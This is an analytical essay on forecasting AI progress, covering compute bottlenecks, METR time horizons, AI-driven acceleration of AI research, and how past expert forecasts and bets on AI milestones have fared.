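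### The forecast under OpenAI's own projection

Whitfill and colleagues then applied the formula to OpenAI's projections of its spending on computing power up to 2030, which The Information reported in September 2025. The projections imply growth close to the past trend until about 2028 and slower growth afterwards. For the years after 2030, Whitfill and colleagues kept the growth rate of 2029–2030. They assumed that computing power per dollar would keep improving as before.

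If the trend continued, AI would complete one-month tasks with 50% reliability in 2029, but slower growth in computing power would delay this to 2033. The slowdown would delay one-month tasks at 80% reliability by seven years, and one-week tasks at 50% reliability by only about two.

A slowdown delays harder milestones more because more of the progress they require comes after it begins. Suppose the doubling time rises from 7 months to 14 at the start of 2029. Each doubling after that date takes 7 months longer, so a milestone two doublings away at that point would arrive 14 months late, and one eight doublings away would arrive 56 months late.

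Requiring higher reliability also adds delay. On METR's curve with the steepness set to 1, the 80% horizon is a quarter of the 50% horizon, or two doublings behind, which adds another 14 months. METR (2026) notes that some tasks are worth automating only at a success rate of 98% or more, because mistakes are costly or hard to detect. On the same curve, the 98% horizon is 1/49 of the 50% horizon, or 5.6 doublings behind, which adds more than three years.

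The forecast is mainly an illustration, as Whitfill and colleagues acknowledge. It relies on one company's plans from 2025, and its starting trend is slower than the recent one, so the calendar dates are probably too late.

### Moving computing power from experiments to training

The derivation assumes that computing power for training and for experiments grows at the same rate. A company short of computing power could instead move some from experiments to training runs, and it would have plenty to move. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that only 10% of OpenAI's R&D compute in 2024 went into final training runs.

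If a company raises that share from 10% to 40%, its training runs become four times larger, but its experiments lose a third of their computing power. With the exponents above, its methods would eventually be about a third less efficient than without the change. Effective compute would still be 2.7 times higher and the time horizon 1.6 times longer. This one-time gain equals less than five months of progress at the old pace.

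Whitfill and colleagues argue that the proportional rule would still hold if the split between training and experiments changed, as long as companies divided computing power according to its returns. By their figures, companies would then use about half their computing power for training. The real share is far lower, so the rule does depend on training and experiments growing together.

### Leaving out the researchers

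The second equation leaves out human labour. When Whitfill and colleagues added it in an appendix, with staff numbers growing 1.6-fold a year, halving the growth of computing power reduced the growth of the time horizon by about 45% instead of 50%, which raised its doubling time from 7 months to about 13.

They gave labour a weight of 0.67 in this calculation and computing power a weight of 0.33, but they swapped the two. Their source, *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025), estimated 0.67 as the weight of computing power. With the weights corrected, the reduction is about 47%, so the mistake hardly matters, and correcting it slightly helps their case.

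A formula with fixed weights assumes that more researchers can always make up for part of a shortage of computing power. Whitfill and Wu tested this assumption in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), using 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek. They estimated the elasticity of substitution, which measures how strongly companies shift between researchers and computing power when their relative prices change. The two inputs can largely replace each other if the elasticity is above 1, while an elasticity of 0 means that more of one is useless without more of the other.

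Their estimate was 2.58 when they measured computing power in operations, but −0.10, not statistically different from 0, when they measured it by the number of experiments a company could run at the size of its latest models. Both figures come from the same data. The price of an operation fell relative to wages, but the price of a full-sized experiment rose because the models kept growing.

Which estimate to believe depends on whether researchers can learn what they need from small experiments. The data cannot settle this, partly because Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research compute. They assumed it was always a third of training compute, but Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate nine times as large.

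### If the power law bends

The levelling off in the test could mean that extra computing power brings smaller and smaller gains. Whitfill and colleagues fitted a curve that allows for this, and the R² rose from 0.949 to 0.972. That is only weak evidence of shrinking gains, because a more flexible curve can't fit worse. But using this curve changes the forecast greatly. The slowdown then delays AI's ability to do one-week tasks at 50% reliability by seven years instead of two, because reaching that ability takes far more computing power. If returns increased with scale, the delays would be shorter than in the main forecast.

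### Whether better methods need more computing power

Better methods may come from theoretical insight, from ideas that work only on fast hardware, or from trying out many candidates. Epoch AI points out in an older essay that algorithms and hardware have contributed about equally to progress in chess engines and in two kinds of problem-solving software. This would be an odd coincidence if insight advanced independently of hardware, but it makes sense if faster hardware makes new methods practical or lets researchers test them.

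Experiments with language models have since shown that some methods do help mainly at large scale. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, started from an earlier estimate that better methods had made training 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. They took a small modern Transformer and removed its improvements one at a time. Most saved less than half of the compute. All the improvements they tested, including the change from the LSTM to the Transformer, together made training 7.9 times more efficient, whereas multiplying their separate gains would have given a factor of 21.7.

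They then trained LSTMs and Transformers at several sizes, which produced the figures Ho cites for the Transformer's growing advantage. Extrapolated to 2023 training runs, the switch to the Transformer gives a 352-fold gain. A better balance between model size and data multiplies this by 3.7, and the remaining improvements multiply it by another 2.6. The total gain is about 3,400-fold, mostly from the first two changes, which are worth more at larger scale.

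In Whitfill and colleagues' model, a shortage of computing power slows progress because researchers run fewer experiments and so discover less. If Gundlach and colleagues are right, it also slows progress because companies benefit less from existing discoveries once their training runs stop growing.

Discovering better methods can also require large experiments. Epoch AI reports that Alex Paino, who helped train GPT-4.5, said many new methods "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale". If the reverse also happens, researchers with little computing power will discard some methods that would have worked well in a large model.

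The main weakness of the study by Gundlach and colleagues is how far it extrapolates. Their largest Transformer had 29 million parameters, and they projected the LSTM results across about five orders of magnitude of compute. The study also covers methods only up to 2023, so it leaves out reasoning models.

In *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, Patel and Han (2026) tested the contribution of data, which Gundlach and colleagues had taken from other studies. They chose a typical published recipe for building a model and a typical public collection of text for each year from 2019 to 2025, then trained small models on combinations of the two. Newer data made training 12 times more efficient, and newer recipes made it 3.7 times more efficient. Together they made it about 15 times more efficient over the six years, or 1.57 times a year, which is much less than the product of the separate gains.

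Filtering text to get better data doesn't require a new data centre, but finding out which filter works takes computing power, because researchers test filters by training models on the results. Most of the collections were also selected from the same crawl of the web, which limits how much more careful selection can help. Patel and Han suspect that better data helps large models less. They add that the main value of new recipes was to make larger training runs possible, for example by keeping them stable. A company whose runs stopped growing would have less use for such recipes.

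The results make it likely that slower growth in computing power would slow the improvement of methods, but they do not show by how much. The largest run in either study used about 10¹⁹ FLOP, and GPT-6 Astra used nearly 100 million times as much. The idea of effective compute adds to the uncertainty because it treats efficiency gains as equivalent to more compute. Erdil, Potlogea and colleagues (2025) warn in *GATE* that better methods may reduce the compute needed for existing abilities faster than they create new ones. A measured tenfold gain in efficiency may then improve frontier capability less than ten times as much training compute would.

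### The acceleration since 2024

The time horizon has grown about 17-fold a year since 2024, much faster than the model would predict. If R&D compute and the time horizon still grew at about the same rate, compute would also have grown about 17-fold a year. But spending on compute has been growing only fourfold a year at Anthropic and threefold at OpenAI, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, and cheaper chips cannot explain so large a gap.

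Some of the acceleration may come from METR's choice of tasks, and some from AI that helps with research. Whatever its cause, the acceleration weakens the model more as an upper bound than as a central forecast. A forecaster can turn a limit on computing power into a limit on capability only by knowing the greatest growth in the time horizon that a given growth in computing power can produce, and the average from 2018 to 2025 has already proved too low.

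### Reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many problems and training strengthens whatever led to correct answers, changed in 2024. It is part of post-training, the stages that follow pretraining. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5...* (2025) explains how reinforcement learning allowed capability to rise without a larger training run.

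Before new post-training techniques arrived, developers typically used about 100 times as much compute for pretraining as for post-training. The new techniques let them cut pretraining compute roughly tenfold and get the same performance. In Epoch AI's illustration, developers could match a model that had cost $200 million to pretrain and $2 million to post-train by spending $20 million on pretraining and $2 million on post-training. OpenAI used this approach to make GPT-5 better than GPT-4.5 at many tasks with less training compute.

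In Whitfill and colleagues' terms, this was a sudden tenfold jump in *A*. With their slope, it would multiply the time horizon by 2.8, about ten months of progress at the old pace. That is far too little to explain the acceleration by itself, because over two years METR's faster rate produces more than 20 times as much growth as its rate for 2019 to 2025. But developers then also increased the compute they used for reinforcement learning, by one estimate tenfold every four months.

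Such growth in post-training compute adds little to the total only while post-training is a small part of it. If post-training starts at 1% of pretraining compute, two tenfold increases make them equal, which takes eight months at that rate. A third tenfold increase would then make the whole training run 5.5 times larger. OpenAI and Anthropic said in early 2025 that they could sustain their pace of growth for no more than one or two years, according to Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and Gradient Updates of 2025*. Epoch AI predicted that GPT-6 would therefore need more training compute than GPT-4.5, and GPT-6 Astra did set a new compute record.

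How long reinforcement learning can replace larger pretraining runs also depends on whether it teaches models new abilities. *Slowdown After 2028* argues that it may mostly bring out abilities the model already acquired in pretraining. If so, slower growth in pretraining would eventually hold back reasoning models too. The mathematical proofs of 2026 are some evidence that reinforcement learning adds more than this, but they do not show how much of the improvement came from a better pretrained model.

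### Computing power spent when a model is used

A company can also get better results from a finished model by letting it work longer. A reasoning model writes out a long chain of intermediate steps before it answers, and it can try several approaches and check the results. The computing power used for this can lengthen the time horizon even if R&D compute stays the same, and neither equation includes it.

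The gains are expensive, because scores tend to rise with the logarithm of the amount of text the model writes. If writing ten times as much text adds five points to a test score, adding another five takes a hundred times the original amount. A company pays for a training run once, but it pays for this text on every task. It may spend a thousand times the usual amount on a famous mathematical problem, but it can't do so for every customer. AI Impacts' definition of high-level machine intelligence requires AI to be cheaper than human workers, so an ability that costs this much would not yet count towards it.

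Some of the computing power that models use for long solutions is needed only temporarily. Developers can collect these solutions, keep the correct ones and train the next model on them, so that it solves the same problems in fewer steps. This works best where a computer can check the answer.

Long reasoning, reinforcement learning and experiments all run on the same stock of chips. Since early 2025, the supply of chips has grown faster than the largest known training run, so companies have had increasingly more chips for these other uses. If total capacity stopped growing, every extra hour of reasoning would take chips away from training, experiments or customers.

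## Whether AI that does AI research removes the limits

A company whose supply of chips stopped growing could still speed up its progress by automating more of its AI research, which means having AI systems do the work of AI researchers and engineers. This creates a feedback loop, often called recursive self-improvement, in which better AI does more research and the research produces methods that make AI better again. In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good argued that an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines, and that an "intelligence explosion" would unquestionably follow. Cunningham and colleagues reply that an explosion might not follow even if AI did all the research, because each improvement may be harder to find than the last and because research needs more than labour.

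### When the loop speeds up and when it fades

Suppose that a company's chips and human staff stay fixed, and count its progress in doublings of the efficiency of its methods. As ideas get harder to find, each doubling takes *h* times as much research effort as the one before. Each doubling also makes the AI better at research, which multiplies the company's research labour by *m*. But labour also needs chips for experiments, so effort grows only by *m*^*w*, where *w* is a weight between 0 and 1. With a weight of 1, labour can do without extra chips entirely. With a weight of 0, extra labour is useless. Doublings come faster and faster if

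*m*^*w* > *h*

This simplifies the condition that Cunningham and colleagues derive. The table shows how long each later doubling takes if the first takes 6 months. It uses *h* = 2, which is roughly what the exponents in Whitfill and colleagues' model imply, and *m* = 6, which is only an illustration.

| Weight of labour | 1st doubling | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 5th | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
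| One half | 6 months | 4.9 | 4.0 | 3.3 | 2.7 | 21 months |
| One third | 6 months | 6.6 | 7.3 | 8.0 | 8.8 | 37 months |
| AI does no research | 6 months | 12 | 24 | 48 | 96 | 186 months |

The loop speeds up if labour has a weight of one half, but slows down if the weight is one third, which is what Ho and Whitfill's estimate leaves for labour. Even the slowing loop makes methods 32 times as efficient in about three years, whereas people working without AI would need more than fifteen. A loop can therefore bring AGI much closer without causing an intelligence explosion.

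Nobody outside the companies has good measurements of *m* or *w*. Cunningham and colleagues instead tried using the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines scores from many benchmarks into one scale. They calculated that the loop would sustain itself if each extra point on the index made AI research at least 15% more productive. They estimated the actual gain at about 9% per point since coding agents appeared, based on engineers' reports of how much AI helps them. They thought the gain had been rising lately, so the loop might cross the threshold soon.

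A loop can also speed up for a while and then stall. Suppose a training run uses half its computing power for each of two processes, and AI can improve only one of them. Cutting that process's computing needs by 90% would reduce the total to 55% of the original, but eliminating them would still leave 50%. Cunningham and colleagues call such episodes growth spurts and consider them likely because AI will probably help most where researchers can easily check results. They also point out that the loop needs only the narrow abilities that improve algorithms. AI research could therefore accelerate while the broader abilities that AGI requires lagged behind.

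### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the best outside evidence of how strong the loop already is. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at the company for eleven weeks. They held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, training compute, staff numbers and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

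METR measured the growth of AECI, Anthropic's own version of the ECI. Since October 2025 the index has risen 1.9 times as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses of the data gave figures between 1.1 and 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. To explain that lower figure, METR suggested that Anthropic's older models may have been better than their recorded scores, which would make the speed-up look larger than it was, or that Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do.

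METR also saw the figures for training compute, and was confident that faster growth in compute had not caused the acceleration.

METR's remaining conclusions are judgments. It thinks Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, though it would not be surprised if the multiple were near 1.3 or 3. It guesses that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) adds that METR gave other factors a larger role in late 2025 and found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

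Outsiders cannot check these judgments because Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers. Chan and Huamani (2026) report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that METR itself warns that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that its team did not fully agree. METR took no payment for the work, but it depends on the companies for future access. Even if it is biased, it's hard to see why it would exaggerate in this direction, since Anthropic had been publicly calling for a slower pace. METR also thought it plausible, in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), that Anthropic's July models had already crossed the company's own early-warning threshold.

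### Other explanations for the faster trend

The blogger nostalgebraist suggested in a November comment on *nostalgebraist's Shortform* that Anthropic was merely catching up to OpenAI. OpenAI's scores on the public index began rising about twice as fast in 2024, when reasoning models appeared. Coding agents were still too weak for anyone to credit them with that change. Anthropic's scores showed no similar change until late 2025, so its acceleration could be the same gain from large-scale reinforcement learning, a year later.

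This explanation fits the public data well. OpenAI's faster pace lasted, so a late start with reinforcement learning could account for Anthropic's whole year, including the months in which METR gives most of the credit to AI. METR's reasons for giving AI that credit are redacted, so outsiders have to decide how far to trust the 80% figure, which is a guess by people who saw the data.

Part of the acceleration might also be a single jump. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's graph and found a good fit with a jump when Mythos, Anthropic's larger class of model, arrived, followed by growth 1.63 times as fast as before. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, concedes that someone looking only at the public models could argue for a jump with no change of pace afterwards, but argues that the scores of Anthropic's unreleased models rule this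 out.

### How much faster researchers would have to work

If AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must have sped up the researchers by much more than that. Training compute grew no faster than before, so better methods have to supply all the extra progress. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) calculates that methods now have to improve three times as fast if they used to account for half of progress, and 2.5 times as fast if they accounted for two thirds. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, uses a range of two to three times.

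Labour has to increase by more than the speed-up in methods, because the supply of chips for experiments has not grown to match. If labour and experimental compute matter equally, the increase in labour has to be the square of the speed-up, so improving methods two to three times faster takes four to nine times the labour. Researchers who discover things faster also run out of easy ideas sooner, so after several months of faster progress the required increase might be about ten times. Anthropic's staff informally estimate about twelve times.

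The agreement is encouraging, but the calculation depends heavily on the weight given to labour. With a weight of one third, the square becomes a cube, and the range of 4 to 9 becomes 8 to 27. In the spring, Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* also put the speed-up of labour much lower, at about 1.55, and called a fourfold speed-up very unlikely. So either the gains grew very quickly in half a year, or AI accounts for less of the acceleration than METR believes.

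### How the AI Futures Project gets from evidence to dates

The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) simulates the feedback loop in three stages. In the first, AI automates coding, which lets a company set up experiments faster. In the second, AI automates "research taste", the skill of choosing directions, picking experiments and learning from the results. The second stage ends with a Superhuman AI Researcher, an AI so good that the company no longer needs human researchers.

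From then on AI improves itself, and faster coding matters less and less because the company runs short of chips for experiments. The outcome depends on whether research taste improves faster than ideas get harder to find. In some simulations superintelligence follows within months, while in others progress stalls until the company gets more chips. Some of the numbers in the project's model come from data, but the others are intuitive guesses.

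Its forecasts have moved in both directions. The table follows Eli Lifland's median date for the full automation of coding.

| Forecast made in | Lifland's median | Main reason for the change |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | 2030 | |
| December 2025 | Mid-2032 | Partly automated research would speed up progress less than the earlier model assumed |
| April 2026 | Mid-2030 | The time horizon was growing faster than expected |
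| August 2026 | January 2030 | New methods, which gave similar dates |

The delay in December came mostly from changes to the model and less from new evidence about AI. In April the evidence mattered more. The *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* reports that Lifland cut his estimate of the time horizon's doubling time from 5.5 months to 4.5, and Daniel Kokotajlo cut his to 4. Claude Opus 4.6 also impressed Kokotajlo enough that he lowered his estimate of the 80% time horizon needed to fully automate coding from three years to one.

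By August the project no longer wanted to rely on time horizons alone, because nobody knows what horizon full automation would need. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) preferred to extrapolate how much AI speeds up software engineers. Kokotajlo assumed that AI made engineers twice as fast, that full automation corresponded to a 20-fold speedup, and that the speedup minus 1 doubled every five months. Growing from 1 to 19 takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, which gives a date of May 2028.

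METR's report on Anthropic then undermined all these forecasts. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated from METR's figures that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their model had given less than a 4% chance of so large an effect by November. In the simulations that matched the new figure, the median date for a Superhuman AI Researcher was February 2027. Simpler extrapolations gave dates from July 2027 to mid-2028.

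All the forecasters now think a Superhuman AI Researcher will probably arrive in 2027, provided there is no substantial deliberate slowdown. Kokotajlo, who had expected it soonest, had previously given a 50% chance that it would arrive before 2029. The forecasters also give a 35 to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028.

Selecting simulations this way makes the forecast depend heavily on a single number. METR would not have been surprised by a total speed-up of 1.3 or 3. If AI is responsible for 80% of it on a logarithmic scale, AI's contribution could be from 1.2 to 2.4, and a forecaster who started from 1.2 would keep very different simulations. A model that gave the result such a low probability may also be wrong in ways that selecting simulations cannot fix. Lifland and colleagues looked for the mistake but came to no firm conclusion.

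### The case that the limits remain

Experiments need chips, however many researchers there are. A company with enough chips for ten full-sized experiments a year can run only ten, whether a hundred people or a million AIs design them. By one of the two measures Whitfill and Wu used, labour could hardly replace computing power. Small experiments would help only partly, because some methods work only at large scale.

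Faster coding also speeds up research by much less than it speeds up coding. Anthropic reported that in the second quarter of 2026 its contributors merged eight times as much code a day as in 2021 to 2024. Suppose a research project used to take ten weeks, with four spent writing code and six spent planning, waiting for experiments and interpreting results. If AI makes the coding eight times faster, the project still takes six and a half weeks, so it is only about 1.5 times as fast. Even if the coding took no time, the project would take six weeks.

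Most of the remaining work needs judgment, which AI has not yet automated. METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training without people. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) uses data from inside OpenAI and Google to compare benchmark extrapolations with the length of task that AI completes in real research there. At 80% reliability, the extrapolations were 33 times too long for OpenAI and 41 times too long for Google.

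People are also poor judges of how much AI helps them. Respondents to an Anthropic survey in April 2026 reported an average speed-up of four times. A METR study published that February found a speed-up of only 1.04 to 1.2 times, although METR thought this was too low because developers who expected AI to help them were less willing to take part. Forecasts based on employees' own estimates may therefore start from a figure several times too high.

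### How far the replies succeed

METR's index measures results, which avoids some of these difficulties. If coding made up too little of research to matter, or if labour were useless without more chips, AI could not have contributed much to a doubling of progress. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, concludes that this evidence counts against the most extreme view of the chip bottleneck. The evidence doesn't test the more moderate view that chips cap the speed-up at several times today's pace, which Davidson finds more plausible. This reply also depends on METR being right to attribute part of the doubling to AI, so someone who accepts nostalgebraist's explanation has no reason to give up any of the objections.

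The objection about coding is weaker than the ten-week project suggests. Kwa (2026) put Anthropic's eightfold increase in code into several standard economic models, assuming the new code was as good and as concise as the old. In every model, coding agents alone more than doubled a researcher's output. Kwa stresses that colleagues at METR disagree. The assumption about quality is also generous, since AI can produce a lot of code that nobody needs.

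The shortage of chips could also matter less as AI's judgment improves. An AI that chooses its experiments well learns more from the same number of them, and a company with plenty of automated labour could turn to research that needs fewer chips. Better AI also earns more money, which buys more chips, although new data centres take years to build. All of this requires AI to acquire the judgment it still lacks. Anthropic's researchers told METR of "signs of life" suggesting that significant autonomous contributions could come soon, and *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports fast progress in the abilities that AI research requires.

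Davidson sees strong evidence that AI will soon automate AI research, because AI already helps more than he had expected and is improving faster. He sees only moderate evidence that progress will keep accelerating afterwards. AI supplies much more labour than he had thought, but he has learned little about how far labour can replace chips, and he thinks the outcome "could still go either way".

That reading seems right, because one year of faster progress at one company, with growing supplies of chips, cannot show what would happen if those supplies stopped growing. Davidson and the AI Futures Project disagree mostly about the years after automation. A forecaster who wants only an earliest date for AGI has to take seriously the possibility that the loop will speed up, even if it is more likely to fade.

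### What happens to a bound based on steady progress

Suppose that in October 2025 a forecaster thought AGI was six years away at Anthropic's pace of the previous year and a half, and took that pace as the maximum. The earliest date would have been October 2031. METR estimates that Anthropic made two years' worth of that progress in the next year. If it kept up the doubled pace, the remaining four years' worth would take two years, and the earliest date would be October 2028. If the pace doubled again, the earliest date would be October 2027, four years before the forecaster's, even if the forecaster was right about how much progress was needed.

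To get a real bound, the forecaster has to argue for a limit on how much AI can speed up its own development. The best candidate is the compute available for experiments. If the supply of chips caps progress at five times the old pace, progress that would have taken four years from October 2026 will still take at least ten months. But a forecaster who already expected AGI around 2030 would hardly change that date after learning of the cap.

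A cap closer to today's pace would restrict forecasts more, but it would be harder to defend. METR's measurement makes a cap much below twofold doubtful, and nobody has yet shown where between twofold and tenfold the true cap lies. The choice of cap matters a great deal if AGI is six years away at the old pace. If it were sixty years away, even a fivefold speed-up would leave more than eleven years.

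## How past limits on near-term progress have fared

Nobody has derived a firm cap on the pace of AI research, so forecasters mostly set near-term limits by judgment. The accuracy of earlier limits is one guide to how far to trust that judgment.

Someone who is 90% confident that AI will not manage a task by a given date should be wrong one time in ten, but progress should exceed a median forecast half the time. If progress exceeds almost all of a large set of median forecasts, the forecasters expected too little.

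### The two feats named in 2017

The panellist who named Winograd schemas was "quite confident" that AI would not get 80 or 90% of them right within two years. In October 2017 the prediction had about a year left to run, according to *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence*. The limit held, and OpenAI's GPT-2 still scored only about 71% in February 2019. Later that year, Keisuke Sakaguchi and colleagues reached 90% with a language model they had first trained on tens of thousands of similar problems, so a three-year limit would have failed.

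The panellist had ruled out success "regardless of the techniques people use". The model that reached 90% used the Transformer, which Google researchers published only in June 2017, so the panellist probably had to judge techniques that did not exist yet. Judging future techniques is possible over a short period, because a new technique takes time to develop, but it gets harder with every year the limit covers.

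The limit on dishes also held, and for much longer. The panellist who named it did not say how confident they were. Five years later, Matthew Barnett and Tamay Besiroglu still thought the task hard enough to include in a public bet. Their version required a robot to wash the dishes, take them out of an ordinary dishwasher and stack them in a cabinet at close to human speed, with an error rate below 1%. They would not accept a video that left out how often the robot failed, so a company could not settle the bet by filming one successful run.

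Both panellists were right about the period they were asked about. Two answers are too few to show that experts set such limits well, but they show that a hesitant expert can set a correct limit.

### The bet of 2022

In April 2022, Barnett and Besiroglu wrote *A concrete bet offer to those with short AGI timelines* in response to a post that gave more than a 30% chance that AI would become extremely dangerous within three to seven years. They listed seven milestones and offered to bet up to $1,000 that AI would reach no more than one of them. Barnett later found fault with nearly every item on the list.

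| Milestone | Barnett's later view |
|---|---|
| Over 80% in every subject of MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge | The trend already pointed to more than 90% within a few years |
| A training run of 10³⁰ FLOP, or one costing $1 billion at cloud prices | The trend in compute would easily get there in 3.5 years |
| Over 90% on MATH, a set of competition problems, without a calculator | About 80% of the problems need only routine steps |
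| Over 80% on the hardest problems in APPS, a programming benchmark | Incorrect programs could pass the tests |
| A gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad | Perhaps easier than an expert had made it sound |
| A robot that washes dishes and puts them away | Probably still a good prediction |
| Fewer than one major mistake per 100,000 miles by Tesla's self-driving software | Most people drive much further than that in a lifetime |

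Barnett conceded in March 2023 and Besiroglu in December 2023, both at least two years before the first deadline of 1 January 2026. Barnett conceded because he expected to lose, and did not claim that AI had already reached two milestones. AI reached two before the deadline. OpenAI's o1 passed 90% on MATH in 2024, and Google DeepMind's Gemini Deep Think won gold at the 2025 Olympiad with 35 points, as Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) notes. The 10³⁰ FLOP threshold is still far off, since GPT-6 Astra used about a thousandth of that.

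The bet was a weaker claim than it looks. Barnett and Besiroglu offered even odds for 2026, which makes sense for anyone who thinks they are more than 50% likely to win. For 2030 they asked for odds of 3:1 in their own favour, so they would risk $1,000 to win $3,000. They would break even with a 25% chance of winning:

0.25 × $3,000 − 0.75 × $1,000 = 0

Someone who thought AI would *probably* reach two of the milestones by 2030 could therefore have offered the same bet, as commenters pointed out at the time. The bet Barnett and Besiroglu lost was closer to a median forecast than to a confident upper bound.

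Daniel Litt, a mathematician at the University of Toronto, made a riskier bet in March 2025. He bet that by 2030 AI would not be able to write papers on its own that were as good as the best few of 2025, at a cost comparable to that of human experts. Litt gave odds of 3:1, which makes sense only for someone at least 75% sure of winning. Besiroglu, now betting on fast progress, took the other side. By February 2026 Litt expected to lose, according to Marginal Revolution's *Daniel Litt on AI and Math* (2026), though the bet has more than three years left.

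### Solving a Millennium problem

Forecasters set several limits on how soon AI would solve one of the Millennium problems. In *Will an AI system solve one of the remaining Millennium Prize Problems*, clearthis and Caracoa asked Metaculus users whether it would happen before July 2025. The 73 respondents gave it a 1% chance, and it did not happen. On 8 September 2026, 14 months after that deadline, OpenAI announced its solution to the Navier–Stokes problem. The company reportedly used as many as 10,000 AI agents and many millions of dollars' worth of computing, according to *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026).

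Limits set over longer periods failed. The writer Benjamin Todd had given a 7% chance that AI would solve such a problem by December 2027, an estimate he calls "woefully off" in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026). One event at 7% could be bad luck, but few forecasters came much closer. The Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) regularly collects predictions from 339 experts. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Tetlock and Karger, 2025) reports that the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium problem by 2040. For 2030 the figure was 20%, according to AIgazine's *LEAP experts forecast 18% of work hours AI-assisted by 2030*.

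The experts also disagreed widely. If the figures in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) are quartiles, a quarter of the experts put the chance for 2040 at 81% or more, and another quarter put it at 30% or less. A large group would therefore have been far less surprised by the events of September than the median suggests.

AI researchers expected the longest wait. In December 2024, more than 1,000 of them gave a median date of about 2054, according to Todd. The previous year's survey had put it 27 years away, or about 2050, according to VentureBeat's *Survey says there’s a 50% chance AI beats humans at all tasks*. In the 2023 survey, described by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, researchers estimated when it would be feasible for AI to solve a long-standing problem such as a Millennium problem "without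 more input from humans". Feasible meant that one of the best-funded laboratories could do it within a year if it chose. A feat can be feasible well before anyone performs it, so the median date for feasibility should come earlier than one for the event itself, which makes the researchers' error larger.

Even so, 2054 was a median, not an upper bound. In the 2023 survey, the researchers' 10% date for high-level machine intelligence was only a sixth as far away as their median date. If their forecasts for the mathematical problem were spread out in the same way, a median of 2054 would imply a 10% chance of a solution by about 2029 and a smaller chance by 2026. Forecasts also depend on how the question is asked. Grace and colleagues found that people who gave probabilities for fixed years put machine intelligence 34 years away, while people who gave years for fixed probabilities put it 17 years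 away.

A much smaller group had come closer. The 17 forecasters on Metaculus' *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem?* (2024) gave a median date of December 2035 and a 26.5% chance of a solution before 2030. For the question to resolve, the AI had to work independently and a peer-reviewed journal had to publish the proof, so an announcement alone was not enough.

### Forecasts of benchmark scores

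Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* grades 421 people's predictions of where AI would stand at the end of 2025. Most had some experience in AI, and half expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030, so as a group they expected unusually fast progress.

| Quantity | When they were asked | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, machine learning research problems (a human expert scores 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
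| SWE-bench Verified, real software problems | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench, cybersecurity competitions | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld, simple tasks on a computer | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |

The median forecast for FrontierMath looks almost perfect, but many forecasters answered after OpenAI announced, while the survey was open, that its o3 model had scored 24%. *How 2025 AI forecasts fared so far* reports that this score already exceeded the median that earlier respondents had forecast for the end of 2025, which was still a year away.

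LEAP's experts were further off. Their median forecast for FrontierMath was 55% by 2027 and 75% by 2030, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. Todd, who joined the panel in August 2025, predicted 32% for the end of 2026 and 97% for 2030. The best score reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. On LiveCodeBench Pro, a set of hard programming problems, Todd expected 23% by the end of 2026, well above the panel's average, but AI had already scored 53% by the end of 2025.

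Todd also gave intervals, whose upper ends are closer to upper bounds than his central estimates are. AI passed the upper end in two of his five forecasts, the ones for these two benchmarks. If 80% intervals are well calibrated, that should happen one time in ten. Five forecasts are too few to prove much, especially since the same advances in reasoning models raised both scores.

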